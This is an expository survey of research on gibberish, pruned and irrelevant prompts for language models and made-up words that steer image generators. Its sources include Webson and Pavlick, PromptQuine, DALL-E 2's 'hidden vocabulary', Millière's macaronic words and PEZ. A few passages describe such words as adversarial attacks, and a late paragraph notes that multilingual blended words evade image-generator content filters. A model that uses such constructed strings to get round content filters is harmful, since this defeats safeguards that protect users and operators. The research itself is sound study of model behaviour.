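Meaningless text could improve a model's score by correcting a bias, even if it conveys nothing about the task or its subject. Suppose a model sorts film reviews by choosing between "great" and "terrible", but is biased toward "great". It gives "great" a probability of 90 percent after a good review and 60 percent after a bad one, so it labels both good. If adding a certain string to every review divides the odds of "great" by three, the probabilities fall to 75 and 33 percent, and the model labels both reviews correctly.

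### Nonsense and irrelevant instructions

AutoPrompt, an early method of searching for prompts, found "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which beat a hand-written prompt for film reviews by six points. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (Wang, Hu and Bing, 2025) tested RLPrompt, which trains a small network to write prompts, on six classification tasks. With RoBERTa-large, RLPrompt's five-token prompts averaged 63.5 percent, compared with 49.1 percent for prompts containing one worked example per category. The advantage disappeared on a newer chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where RLPrompt averaged 67.5 percent and the worked examples averaged 69.6 percent.

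Readable instructions can also help for reasons unrelated to their meaning. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) studied a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates for joining the two sentences. Some asked the right question, such as "Are we justified in saying that", while others asked a misleading one, such as whether the text was sports news. An irrelevant template inserted a cooking tip: "If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong." Empty templates joined the sentences without adding any text.

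The models then learned the task from up to 256 labelled examples. They learned just as fast with irrelevant templates as with suitable ones. This was true even of the largest GPT-3, which was given its examples in the prompt instead of being trained on them. Empty templates did far worse, so even irrelevant text helped, perhaps just by separating the two sentences. One empty template for the model ALBERT put the blank for the answer between the sentences, and after 32 examples it worked nearly as well as the average suitable instruction.

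Labelled examples could make an instruction redundant by showing a model what the task is, but they can't explain the results of tests without examples. In those tests, most models scored barely above chance. The exception was T0, a family of models trained to follow written instructions. Its 3-billion-parameter version did as well with misleading templates as with suitable ones. Only T0++, which was trained on the most datasets, showed clear differences between all the types of template. Training on more varied instructions therefore seems to make wording matter more, so Webson and Pavlick's result may not hold for current chat models.

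### A vector prompt and its nearest words

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, separated performance from apparent meaning more completely, using soft prompts. A natural way to interpret these learned vectors is to replace each one with the token whose own vector is closest. The team trained prompts to solve one task while this translation spelled out a text of the team's choice:

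total loss = loss on the task + γ × distance from the chosen text's vectors

With γ at 0.01, they tried 62 irrelevant texts on five classification tasks with GPT-2 Large. Half of the texts were instructions for other tasks, and the rest were random sentences from a large text collection. Average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.3 percent lower than with unrestricted soft prompts of the same length, depending on the task. With one prompt, the model sorted news stories by topic with 89.2 percent accuracy, although the prompt's nearest words were an instruction to combine two facts and write down the conclusion. With another, it rated film reviews, although the prompt translated into a line of computer code. Prompts that translated into a correct description of the task did no better, losing 1.6 percent on average.

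This is possible because many vectors translate into the same token. Khashabi and colleagues translated each vector into the token whose own vector gave the highest dot product, which is found by multiplying the matching numbers in two vectors and adding the results. If "cat" had the vector (1, 0) and "dog" had (0, 1), then (0.9, 0.8) and (5, −3) would both translate into "cat", but a model could respond to them very differently. Real vectors have many more numbers, and every layer of the model can amplify small differences between them. The effect was stronger in larger models. On film reviews, the accuracy loss fell from 1.2 percent with the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2 percent with the largest. Prompts of four vectors were usually too short to both do the task and spell out the chosen text.

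Waywardness can't explain how gibberish text works, because each real token has one fixed vector, while a soft prompt's vectors can be adjusted freely. It does show that the words nearest to a soft prompt can't be read as a description of what the prompt does.

### Pruning worked examples into gibberish

Wang and colleagues started from readable prompts and only deleted tokens. Their partial context hypothesis is that a natural prompt may contain a subset of tokens that, kept in the original order, works much better than the whole prompt. Such a subset might even perform as well as the gibberish that other algorithms assemble from the full vocabulary.

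Their simpler method goes through the prompt from left to right, deletes one token at a time and measures accuracy on 200 held-out examples. It keeps a deletion if accuracy stays above about 96 percent of the best so far, because a small loss may make a later gain possible. It repeats the pass until it can't delete any more tokens, then returns the best prompt it found.

The stronger method, PromptQuine, imitates evolution:

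1. Start with 30 identical copies of the prompt.
2. Draw a few prompts at random and pick the best of them as a parent.
3. Copy the parent and delete one to four random tokens.
4. Score each new prompt on a small set of labelled examples, using the reward from RLPrompt.
5. Let only new prompts compete for the next generation, so that an early success can't take over.
6. At the end, retest the highest scorers on the 200 held-out examples and keep the best.

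A pruning search with one example per category tries up to 10,000 prompts. One task is to classify sentences from film pages as subjective or objective. The objective example in the original prompt summarized a film about three roadworkers who find the world's biggest nugget. Pruning reduced it to "Sentence nug a about group three the's nug, instant million thinkView" and removed its label, "objective". With a suitable instruction added to the prompt, pruning raised accuracy from 69.3 percent to 80.6 percent.

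The table shows average accuracy in percent on the six classification tasks. Promptbreeder also evolves prompts, but it uses a language model to rewrite readable instructions. The team placed these instructions before the same kind of worked examples.

| Model | Worked examples | RLPrompt | Promptbreeder | PromptQuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 49.1 | 63.5 | 62.5 | 66.5 |
| GPT-2 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 50.6 | 58.6 |
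| Gemma-7B-It | 61.5 | 66.0 | 67.6 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69.6 | 67.5 | 75.8 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 72.6 | 68.7 | 78.7 | 81.0 |

PromptQuine beat the unpruned examples on every model and RLPrompt on all but GPT-2. The comparison with RLPrompt somewhat favours pruning, because RLPrompt's five tokens include no worked examples. The unpruned prompts are also a weak baseline, since the team drew their examples at random and did not try to improve them. Promptbreeder, which searches for better prompts but keeps the instructions readable, achieved 55 to 78 percent of PromptQuine's gain, depending on the model, so much of the improvement probably comes from the search itself rather than from gibberish.

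Pruning was less reliable for arithmetic. With one worked solution in the prompt, PromptQuine raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on school problems from 68.0 to 76.4 percent, but left Qwen2-7B at about 84 percent. The Llama model reached 78.5 percent with eight unpruned solutions. In a separate test without worked solutions, the older model InstructGPT solved 81.5 percent of simple problems with a well-known instruction to work step by step, and 86.7 percent with the pruned version, "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer", which is still quite easy to understand.

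### What pruned prompts may be doing

Many of the pruned classification prompts kept their label words, such as "terrible" and "great". Removing these words lowered accuracy slightly on average, and also removing the cue before them, such as "Sentiment:", lowered it much more. This suggests that the layout left after removing only the label words still shows the model what kind of answer to give.

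This doesn't explain another experiment as easily. Wang and colleagues had a model label film reviews with the arbitrary words "Necklace" and "2" instead of "terrible" and "great". With unpruned examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct labeled 58.0 percent of reviews correctly, where guessing would give about 50. One pruned prompt raised this to 90.2 percent, although it no longer contained either "Necklace" or "2", so the model can't have learned from the prompt which word stood for which sentiment. More likely, the search found a context in which the relative probability of the two words happened to correlate with sentiment. Results varied widely between prompts, and the worst did no better than chance.

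The team also tried adding a line of text above the pruned examples. They chose from 30 apt instructions and from the irrelevant texts that Khashabi and colleagues had used, and printed one prompt of each type per task. Accuracy with Llama-3-8B-Instruct was:

| Task | Apt instruction | Random sentence | Instruction for another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective | 80.6% | 85.5% | 84.5% |
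| Topic of a news story | 85.1% | 88.3% | 88.0% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 68.6% | 72.2% | 74.4% |

The team presents these as intriguing examples, not as averages, and it had twice as many irrelevant texts to choose from as apt ones. These examples show that an irrelevant line can score higher than an apt one, but not how often. Even small changes to the readable parts of a template had large effects. On the third task, accuracy after pruning ranged from 60.8 to 75.1 percent across three templates that asked for the same judgement in slightly different words and layouts.

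### Searching for irrelevant instructions

Batorski and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, to write their readable but irrelevant instructions, starting with 24 candidates for each benchmark. They tested the candidates on training questions and gave the best five back to the model as material for 24 new ones. They did this three times, producing 96 candidates per benchmark, and chose the winner using separate validation questions. The search used only the tested model's answers, with no access to its gradients or probabilities.

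The list of banned words depended on the benchmark. For example, medical prompts couldn't mention diagnosis or patients, and prompts for murder mysteries couldn't mention clues or deduction. The team also told the writing model to avoid words such as "correct", "precise" and "verify", and to prefer a mysterious tone. The winning prompt for Qwen3.5-27B on school arithmetic describes an archivist who burns a scroll until a single symbol survives.

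Average accuracy in percent over seven benchmarks was:

| Model | Step-by-step prompt | Best general prompt | PromptWizard | Irrelevant, one per benchmark | Irrelevant, one for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.9 | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 | 34.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.8 | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 73.3 |

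The seven general prompts are standard instructions, such as asking a model to plan first or reread the question. PromptWizard is an optimizer that is given the task and adapts its prompt to it. Irrelevant prompts clearly beat every alternative only on Qwen3.5-27B. On the Llama model, they scored less than two points higher than step-by-step prompting, and a different general prompt did slightly better. On the smallest model, the step-by-step prompt was best.

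### Testing the explanations

Batorski and colleagues did rule out one simple explanation, that longer prompts work better. PromptWizard's prompts were nearly three times as long as theirs.

They also argue that the winning prompts aren't disguised descriptions of the task. When they converted prompts and task descriptions into vectors and compared them, the irrelevant prompts were about as far from the tasks as random text was. But many of the prompts are easy to read as metaphors for the task. One for multiple-choice questions describes six beams for a bridge, five of them cracked, short or warped, and asks for the letter of the beam that holds the load. A person would read this as an instruction to eliminate the bad options and choose the good one. Banning a subject's vocabulary doesn't remove that meaning, and a general vector comparison could easily miss it.

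The same is true of prompts that the team optimized to produce particular answers. The one for prime numbers is a request for a result that "cannot be arranged in rows or split into smaller pieces", which is close to a definition of a prime. It was too indirect to be of much use, as Qwen3.5-27B gave prime answers 15 percent of the time with such prompts and 66 percent when told plainly to give a prime.

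Answer format explains at most part of the higher scores. Every irrelevant prompt asks for a last line beginning "Final answer:", and the team says it added the same requirement to its hand-written prompts. When Qwen3.5-0.8B was tested on the murder mysteries, the format instruction alone left accuracy near chance, and adding a role, a duty and a tone of voice raised it. Format probably explains some of the failures when prompts were moved between benchmarks. With a prompt found for medical questions, the smallest model scored 0.1 percent on arithmetic, presumably because the prompt made it answer with a letter.

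A more serious concern is that the experiments cut off every reply at 256 tokens, so a model that worked through a hard problem in detail could run out of space before giving its answer. Many of the irrelevant prompts include instructions to be brief, which could help the model avoid this. The shared prompt for Qwen3.5-27B contains only an instruction to remove all context and justification and give the bare result, with no mention of an archivist or bridge. It scored as well as the prompts made for each benchmark.

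The gains over step-by-step prompting also fit this explanation. They were largest, at 25 and 21 points, on two sets of difficult exam questions. There was no gain on easy science questions, but the model already got 96 percent of those right. Batorski and colleagues neither raised the limit nor reported how many replies it cut short. They also didn't test how much rigid answer scoring contributed, even though they cite earlier work on it. Software that looks for an answer in a fixed place will mark a correct reply as wrong if it is unfinished or badly formatted. Webson and Pavlick avoided this problem because they compared the probabilities of fixed answer words.

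Selection also affects this comparison, because each irrelevant prompt was the best of 96, while the general prompts were fixed in advance. If 96 prompts differed in true accuracy with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would beat the average by about 7. The final scores come from new questions, so the winning prompts do work, but the comparison partly measures the benefit of searching. PromptWizard also searches, but in a different way. Batorski and colleagues didn't run their own search on prompts about the task. Doing so would have shown whether irrelevance raises or lowers accuracy.

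### Mixing gibberish with English

In another experiment, the team asked for prompts made mostly of invented strings such as "b9#yk-w3", with at most about 20 ordinary English words before the final formatting rule. They tested these prompts on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | Best general prompt | Readable irrelevant prompt | Gibberish mixed with English |
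|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7% | 32.2% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 31.9% | 29.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% |

The first column comes from the paper's main results. The paper's table for this experiment lists lower best general scores for Llama and OLMo, 28.9 and 25.6 percent, which makes the gibberish look better than it was. The scores also imply a test set of only 90 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, and 29 percent is hard to distinguish from guessing.

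The result for Qwen3.5-27B is large enough to take seriously, but the invented strings may have contributed nothing to it. The winning prompt also includes the English phrases "Pick the mark", "No extra text" and "Do not write more", which together are a clear instruction to answer briefly. The team didn't test these phrases separately from the invented strings.

The mixture of gibberish and scraps of English was much less effective at making the model always choose option A. With Qwen3.5-27B, the gibberish prompts worked 56.7 percent of the time, compared with 99.7 percent for readable prompts, which used images such as a cave in which only the first breath is visible. A few scraps of English were enough to get a brief answer, but only sentences that expressed the idea of always taking the first option reliably got the model to do so.

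## Made-up words in text-to-image models

A made-up phrase can steer an image generator, and people can sometimes find one without a search algorithm. In 2022, two researchers reported that DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's image generator, drew birds in response to "Apoploe vesrreaitais". They had copied the phrase from garbled text in one of the model's own images. Their finding started a dispute about whether DALL-E 2 had a secret language. The most likely explanation is that these systems split unfamiliar words into fragments, some of which already have associations.

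### From letters to a picture

Most image generators consist of a text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, and an image model, which uses those vectors to produce a picture. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each of many steps. A number called the seed determines the starting noise, so one prompt can produce many different pictures when the seed changes.

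To make the picture follow the prompt, many systems make two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerate the difference:

guided prediction = p₀ + s × (p₁ − p₀)

Here p₀ is the prediction without the prompt, p₁ is the prediction with it, and s is the guidance scale. At a scale of 9, the prompt shifts the prediction at each step nine times as far as it otherwise would. A nonsense word that only slightly affects the prediction can therefore visibly change the finished picture.

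DALL-E 2 and early versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, rely on a text encoder called CLIP. *oboro* (2025), a paper on a newer generator, explains that CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts to give a picture and a matching caption similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

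CLIP's tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pairs. The tokenizer splits an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces, down to single letters if necessary, so the encoder can process any string of letters. Each piece has a vector shaped by the words that contained it in training, and the image model always produces some picture from the encoder's output.

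### Words copied from pictures

DALL-E 2 was bad at spelling, and a request for an image of the word "airplane" often produced gibberish lettering. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, asked for pictures likely to contain text, such as two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles. They copied the lettering as well as they could read it and used it as a new prompt. Daras and Dimakis presented the work at a workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Their main examples were:

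| Copied text | Scene it came from | Pictures it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Vicootes | Farmers talking about vegetables | Vegetables |
| Apoploe vesrreaitais | Farmers talking about vegetables | Birds, sometimes flying insects |
| Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons | Farmers talking about vegetables | Bugs or pests about half the time, otherwise mostly other animals |
| Wa ch zod ahaakes rea. | Whales talking about food | Seafood |

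The researchers also put "eating" between the bird phrase and the bug phrase, and only some of the resulting pictures showed birds eating bugs. They describe the bird phrase as much more robust than the bug phrase, but give no exact success rate for the bird phrase alone or for the combined prompt. If the bug phrase works only half the time, the combined prompt is unlikely to work more often.

Unlike the searches behind evil twins and LM Babel, this method uses no loss, gradient or access to the model's internals. People copied candidate strings from DALL-E 2's output and chose among them. Many of these strings produced unrelated pictures, and finding a robust one took a lot of experimentation. Anyone who tries enough strings will find a few that seem consistent by luck.

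The interpretation was also flexible. The farmers were supposed to be discussing vegetables, so a phrase that produces birds looks like a mismatch. Daras and Dimakis suggest that the farmers may have been talking about birds that interfere with their vegetables. A phrase for rain, tractors or insects could have been explained just as easily.

### The dispute over a secret language

Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, replied on Twitter that DALL-E 2 had no secret language, or at least that nobody had found one yet. The supposed meanings changed when he added ordinary words. Adding "3D render" to the phrase said to mean bugs produced undersea creatures and rocks, according to Vice's *Image Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand*. Adding "cartoons" produced grandmothers, according to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*.

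Hilton conceded that the bird phrase produced birds every time and that there was "for sure something to this". Hilton's best guess was that this happened by random chance, or perhaps because the phrase looked like a two-part scientific name.

Daras answered that the vocabulary seemed robust in easy prompts and sometimes in neutral ones, but not in hard ones. The strings might leave the generator with low confidence, so small changes pushed it in random directions. Daras also argued that this was an adversarial attack, which doesn't have to work every time, and that unpredictable behaviour would be a serious security problem even if it occurred one time in ten.

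That reply supports the concern about security better than the claim about a vocabulary. An attacker may need a phrase to work only occasionally, but a word has to mean roughly the same thing in different sentences. The bug phrase does not. The bird phrase comes closer, since it kept producing things that fly when Daras and Dimakis asked for different artistic styles.

In a Twitter thread, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach (2022) agreed that a random string can consistently produce one kind of picture, but called the connection with the lettering in DALL-E 2's images spurious. The model couldn't spell, and it produced different "secret words" every time. Researchers could test this by comparing strings copied from pictures with equally strange strings from elsewhere. If the lettering contained a code, the copied strings would more often produce pictures of the subject in their original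 captions. Daras and Dimakis report no such comparison.

### Bird families in the fragments

*Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (Millière, 2022) suggests that the phrase may produce birds because "Apoploe" resembles the scientific names of two bird families, Apodidae (swifts) and Ploceidae (weavers). The word joins the beginnings of the two names and shares their initial tokens under CLIP's tokenizer. Captions of bird photographs often include scientific names, so CLIP may well have associated these tokens with birds.

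Daras and Dimakis had looked for misspelled words from other languages in their strings and found none. That doesn't rule out the subword account, which requires only pieces of words. The account could also explain why the meanings are unstable, because a few fragments have a weak effect that a familiar word such as "cartoon" can easily outweigh. It is also consistent with Hilton's guess about scientific names. But Millière offered it only as a possible and perhaps partial explanation of one phrase, and didn't test whether the birds would disappear if the first letters changed.

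### Words built on purpose

Millière did show that people can construct such words deliberately. One method, macaronic prompting, takes the name of a single thing in several languages and fuses parts of those names. All of these examples worked on DALL-E 2:

| Subject | Fused word | Words it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | uccoisegeljaros | uccelli, oiseaux, Vögel, pájaros |
| Butterfly | farpapmaripterling | farfalla, papillon, mariposa, Schmetterling |
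| Rabbit | coniglapkaninc | coniglio, lapin, Kaninchen |
| Firefighter | feuerpompbomber | Feuerwehrmann, pompiere, bombero |

The fused words also sometimes worked in English sentences. For example, the prompt "An eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling" was meant to produce an image of a lizard eating a butterfly.

The pieces of a made-up word don't have to match CLIP's tokens. Millière cut the words for birds at arbitrary points to make "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro", which worked just as well. This complicates the simplest subword account, in which a token carries its association from one word to another, because the tokenizer may not split the new word into the pieces Millière joined. The encoder probably also responds to the overall resemblance between the new word and the real ones.

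Some fused words also worked on DALL-E mini, a smaller model with a different design, tokenizer and training data, but others failed. "Farpapmaripterling" produced mushrooms on DALL-E mini, although the rearranged "maripofarterling" produced butterflies on both models. "Voiscellpajaraux" produced houses. Millière suggests that the word may have led DALL-E mini to produce French-looking architecture because it looks French.

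A second method, evocative prompting, uses made-up words that look like a certain kind of word but needn't contain a piece of any particular word. "Vacyloraxin" resembles the name of a medicine and produced medicine-related pictures. "Woldenbüchel" produced German or Austrian villages, and "Valtorigiano" produced old Italian towns. "Beaussoncour" produced historic French towns on DALL-E 2 but something like seventeenth-century French portraits on DALL-E mini. Mixing in English makes the result more specific. "Flyosus wingensis" produced flying insects and "watosus swimensis" produced aquatic animals, though most people could guess both from the English parts.

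Millière's evidence consists of sample pictures, mostly from two models, with no success rates. The samples for the fused words weren't picked for quality, but Millière chose the words by hand. It is also hard to predict how a given model will respond to a new word. Still, the study shows that people can design nonsense words to produce a chosen kind of image, which they could not do by copying lettering from pictures.

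### Counting how often nonsense is consistent

*Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) provides the systematic count that the earlier studies lack. Fraser put 354 strings into Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model that uses CLIP, and generated 16 pictures from each. Most of the strings were nonsense words made from parts of English words with shared associations, such as "cr-" in "crash" and "crush" or "-oid" in "android". Each string's score is the share of its 16 pictures whose closest match, among all 5,664 pictures, came from the same string.

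| Kind of string | Number | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestive parts, such as "snudgeoid" | 200 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Random but pronounceable, such as "diwoz" | 100 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Unpronounceable, such as "nkblq" | 50 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Known examples, such as "mushroom" | 4 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The known examples include "crungus", a nonsense word that became famous in 2022 because image generators drew a consistent creature for it.

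If the strings had no effect, a picture's closest match would come from the same string about 0.3 percent of the time. Even for the unpronounceable strings, the average rate was about 50 times that, although at least half of them had no such matches. This supports the idea that some arbitrary letters produce a strong signal by accident.

It also gives some support to Hilton's guess about chance. Three of the 150 random strings had a perfect score. Two happened to be real words, "gopis" (milkmaids in Hindu tradition) and "coxen" (from Coxen's fig parrot), and the third was "wtxmtb". The test used Stable Diffusion 1.5, not DALL-E 2, but a person testing dozens of strings on either model could reasonably expect to find a consistent one.

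Fraser attributes the higher scores of the suggestive words to sound symbolism, the tendency of certain sounds to suggest certain meanings. Resemblance to familiar written words explains the scores at least as well. Fraser highlights three words with perfect scores and no known source in the training data. "Snudgeoid" produced robots, "crashax" produced dune buggies, and "broomix" produced characters in the style of the Asterix comics. Fraser rejected a similar word, "crashor", because it contains "crash", but kept "crashax", which also contains "crash", and "broomix", which contains "broom". Spelling the same sounds in unfamiliar ways, such as with "kr" for "cr", would help separate the effect of sound from that of familiar written words.

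### Searching through CLIP

Daras and Dimakis suspected that the vector for their bird phrase lay close to the vector for "bird", and suggested looking for such strings by attacking CLIP directly. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, developed a search of this kind to recover a prompt from a picture. Their algorithm is PEZ, which did badly in the comparison with GCG at making chat models write exact text. Matching a picture is a looser goal, and PEZ does much better at it. The loss is

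L = 1 − cos(f(P), g(x))

Here f(P) is CLIP's vector for the prompt and g(x) is its vector for the target picture. The search repeats these steps:

1. Take a set of adjustable vectors, one for each position in the prompt. At the start, they are the vectors of real tokens.
2. Find the real token whose vector is closest to each one. This is called projection.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for the prompt made of those real tokens.
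4. Use that gradient to move the adjustable vectors, not the projected ones.

After 3,000 rounds, PEZ projects the vectors one last time and returns the text.

A simple example shows why the fourth step matters. Suppose two tokens lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and a vector starts at 0 and moves 0.2 toward 1 with each gradient step. If the search replaced the vector with the nearest token after every step, the vector would return to 0 each time and never reach 1. PEZ keeps the intermediate values, so the vector moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, which is closer to the token at 1.

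PEZ does not run the image generator during its search. Wen and colleagues gave the finished prompts to Stable Diffusion 2, which has the same text encoder as the CLIP model used in the search. They then used a larger CLIP model to measure how similar the new pictures were to the targets. They mainly compared PEZ with CLIP Interrogator, a tool that writes a caption and adds phrases from a bank of artist names and popular prompt terms.

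| Method | Tokens | Web images | Everyday photos | Celebrity portraits | AI-generated art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| CLIP Interrogator | About 77 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

With eight tokens, PEZ scored nearly as high as a tool that used almost ten times as many. The soft prompt, whose vectors could take any value, scored well below PEZ on all four sets. Its vectors suited CLIP's similarity score but didn't transfer well to the generator. Similarly, lengthening PEZ's prompts kept improving the score used in the search, but the pictures were best at about 16 tokens.

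The prompts mix ordinary words with gibberish and emoji, so much of their content is readable, as it is in many evil twins. The prompt for a target image of a campfire under the Milky Way contained "campfire" and "milkyway". Another prompt, which captured the style of several illustrations, included "resonvillains stargazing illustration tutorials". Wen and colleagues could add this prompt after phrases such as "a tiger in the style of".

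A high CLIP score doesn't guarantee that a prompt will reproduce the original picture well. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) compared PEZ, GCG and other searches with methods that write ordinary descriptions, using 100 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. The searches raised CLIP similarity, but captions from a standard captioning model often led to pictures more like the originals. Searching with the image generator would avoid relying on CLIP, but GCG at its usual settings would have to generate at least 512 pictures at every step.

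### Newer generators

Most of these experiments used models from 2022. Newer generators often supplement or replace CLIP with a larger text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 combine CLIP with T5, a language model from Google, while versions of FLUX.2 use the language models Mistral or Qwen. A better encoder should recognise rare words and foreign names more often, but it still turns invented words into vectors.

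The fragments may still matter a lot. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced each word's vector with its average over unrelated sentences, which removed any information about the rest of the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 still produced pictures about as good as usual, as long as the averages kept the word's position. For many simple prompts, averages for separate tokens were enough.

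Complex prompts worked better when the encoder had joined fragments into words. "Housework" and "workhouse", for example, are both made of the tokens "house" and "work". Spingarn and colleagues estimate that T5 splits about 32 percent of the words in a large set of captions, so it routinely combines fragments. They left out misspelled and rare words because the generators often failed on them even with normal encoding. Their results therefore suggest one way invented words could still have an effect, but they don't show how often this happens.

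The most direct recent evidence on fused words comes from *MacPrompt* (2026), a study of how such words evade content filters. It found that multilingual blends for everyday subjects such as cats and cars still produced the intended pictures. The evidence for words copied from images is much thinner, with only one informal example. Weaviate's *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, a short post on the software company's website, reports that the method worked on DALL-E 3, with "cagama gur gerano" standing for a fantasy creature. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 still produced garbled lettering that could be copied.

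A generator can also produce consistent pictures when it doesn't recognise a prompt. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) tested Midjourney 6.1 with 130 prompts it was unlikely to recognise, including altered words such as "tractoajrte", web addresses, and Finnish and Tagalog words. They found ten "default images" that recurred across unrelated prompts, among them a woman with a bird in place of a hat. One prompt could lead to several of these images, and many prompts could lead to the same one, so the prompts did not work like a vocabulary. Known words in a longer prompt usually overrode the unknown ones, much as "3D render" had overridden the bug phrase.

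A fair test of a made-up word therefore has to check that other made-up words don't produce the same picture. Fraser's score includes this check, which a row of similar pictures from one prompt can't replace. People's impressions are also unreliable. Simonen and colleagues replaced "raven" with "Greagoft" in a prompt for a woman with a raven on her head, then showed 48 people the resulting picture beside the original prompt. Participants rated their satisfaction at 4.9 out of 7 on average, higher than the 4.6 for an accurate picture from another prompt. When the missing words were "leaves and flowers", the change was easier to notice and the rating fell to 2.6. The researchers expect default images to become rarer as models learn more words, but not to disappear.

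Gibberish prompts are no longer the best way to recreate a picture. *POET* (2025), a tool for creative prompting, still uses PEZ-like projection, but its prompts are mostly readable, with a few nonsense words. *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that such methods still have a weakness, because their optimized vectors often lie far from any real token. In *PromptEvolver*, Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026) instead have a model that handles images and text describe the target. It then combines and edits the descriptions, and the search keeps those whose FLUX.2 pictures most resemble the target. The method beat PEZ while keeping its prompts readable. Asking for many descriptions and choosing the best could also match or beat more complex searches.

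Commercial services are also harder to test, because some have a language model rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it. The language model could turn a nonsense word into "a small furry creature with large eyes", and the pictures would then be consistent even though the image model never processed the word. With open models such as FLUX.2, researchers can send the original string straight to the encoder, so these models are better suited to testing whether the effects seen in 2022 persist.

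## Which tokens in a gibberish prompt do the work

A made-up word can steer an image generator because the generator associates the word's fragments with particular things. Researchers can measure what each token in a language model's gibberish prompt contributes by deleting, replacing or moving it and running the model again. Most tokens affect the output, but some do so much more than others, and the last one usually has the largest effect.

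Rakotonirina and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of this kind. They had a model continue fragments of Wikipedia sentences, with the model picking the most probable token at each step. They discarded continuations that resembled the real article, since the model might have memorized those, and then searched for ten-token prompts that reproduced each remaining continuation exactly. The main results come from 208 of these prompts for Pythia-6.9B, and they repeated the tests on five other models with up to 12 billion parameters.

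### Deleting tokens

The deletion test removes each token in turn and checks whether the shorter prompt still produces the exact continuation. If it does, the test repeats on the shorter prompt, stopping when every further deletion changes the output. On Pythia-6.9B, the test removed at least one token from 73 percent of the prompts, and an average of 2.6 tokens from each of those. Across all prompts, the average was about 1.9 tokens, or 19 percent of the prompt.

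Spare tokens probably arise because the search fixes the length of the prompt in advance. If eight tokens are enough to produce the continuation, the algorithm still has to put something in the other two places. The number of spare tokens varies a lot between models:

| Model | Prompts tested | Share with a spare token | Spare tokens per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,473 | 60% | 1.2 |
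| Pythia-6.9B | 208 | 73% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-12B | 129 | 86% | 2.9 |
| OLMo-1B | 500 | 60% | 1.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 115 | 60% | 1.2 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 104 | 27% | 0.4 |

The Pythia rows suggest that larger models need fewer tokens, but OLMo-1B and the larger OLMo-7B had the same rate. The chat-trained OLMo had by far the fewest spare tokens. Perhaps a chat model is harder to steer into continuing a Wikipedia sentence, so the search needs all ten token positions, but the study doesn't test this.

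How odd a token looks is a poor guide to whether it can be spared. On Pythia-1.4B, digits, punctuation, code fragments and unusual characters made up 32.9 percent of the deleted tokens and 24.5 percent of those that remained. The other two-thirds of the deleted tokens looked like language, and typical examples were "I", "also" and "they".

Rakotonirina and colleagues also inserted three tokens at random places in natural prompts. They compared the continuations before and after using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many words and short phrases two texts share. The score was 0.40 when the inserted tokens were ones that the deletion test always removed from gibberish prompts, and 0.37 when they were ones it always kept. This gap is small, so whether a token can be removed must depend mainly on the prompt around it.

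### The last token

The deletion test almost never removed the last token. A language model calculates its next-token probabilities from the vector at the last position, and earlier tokens affect them only through information the layers carry to that position. The last token also has to lead into whatever comes next.

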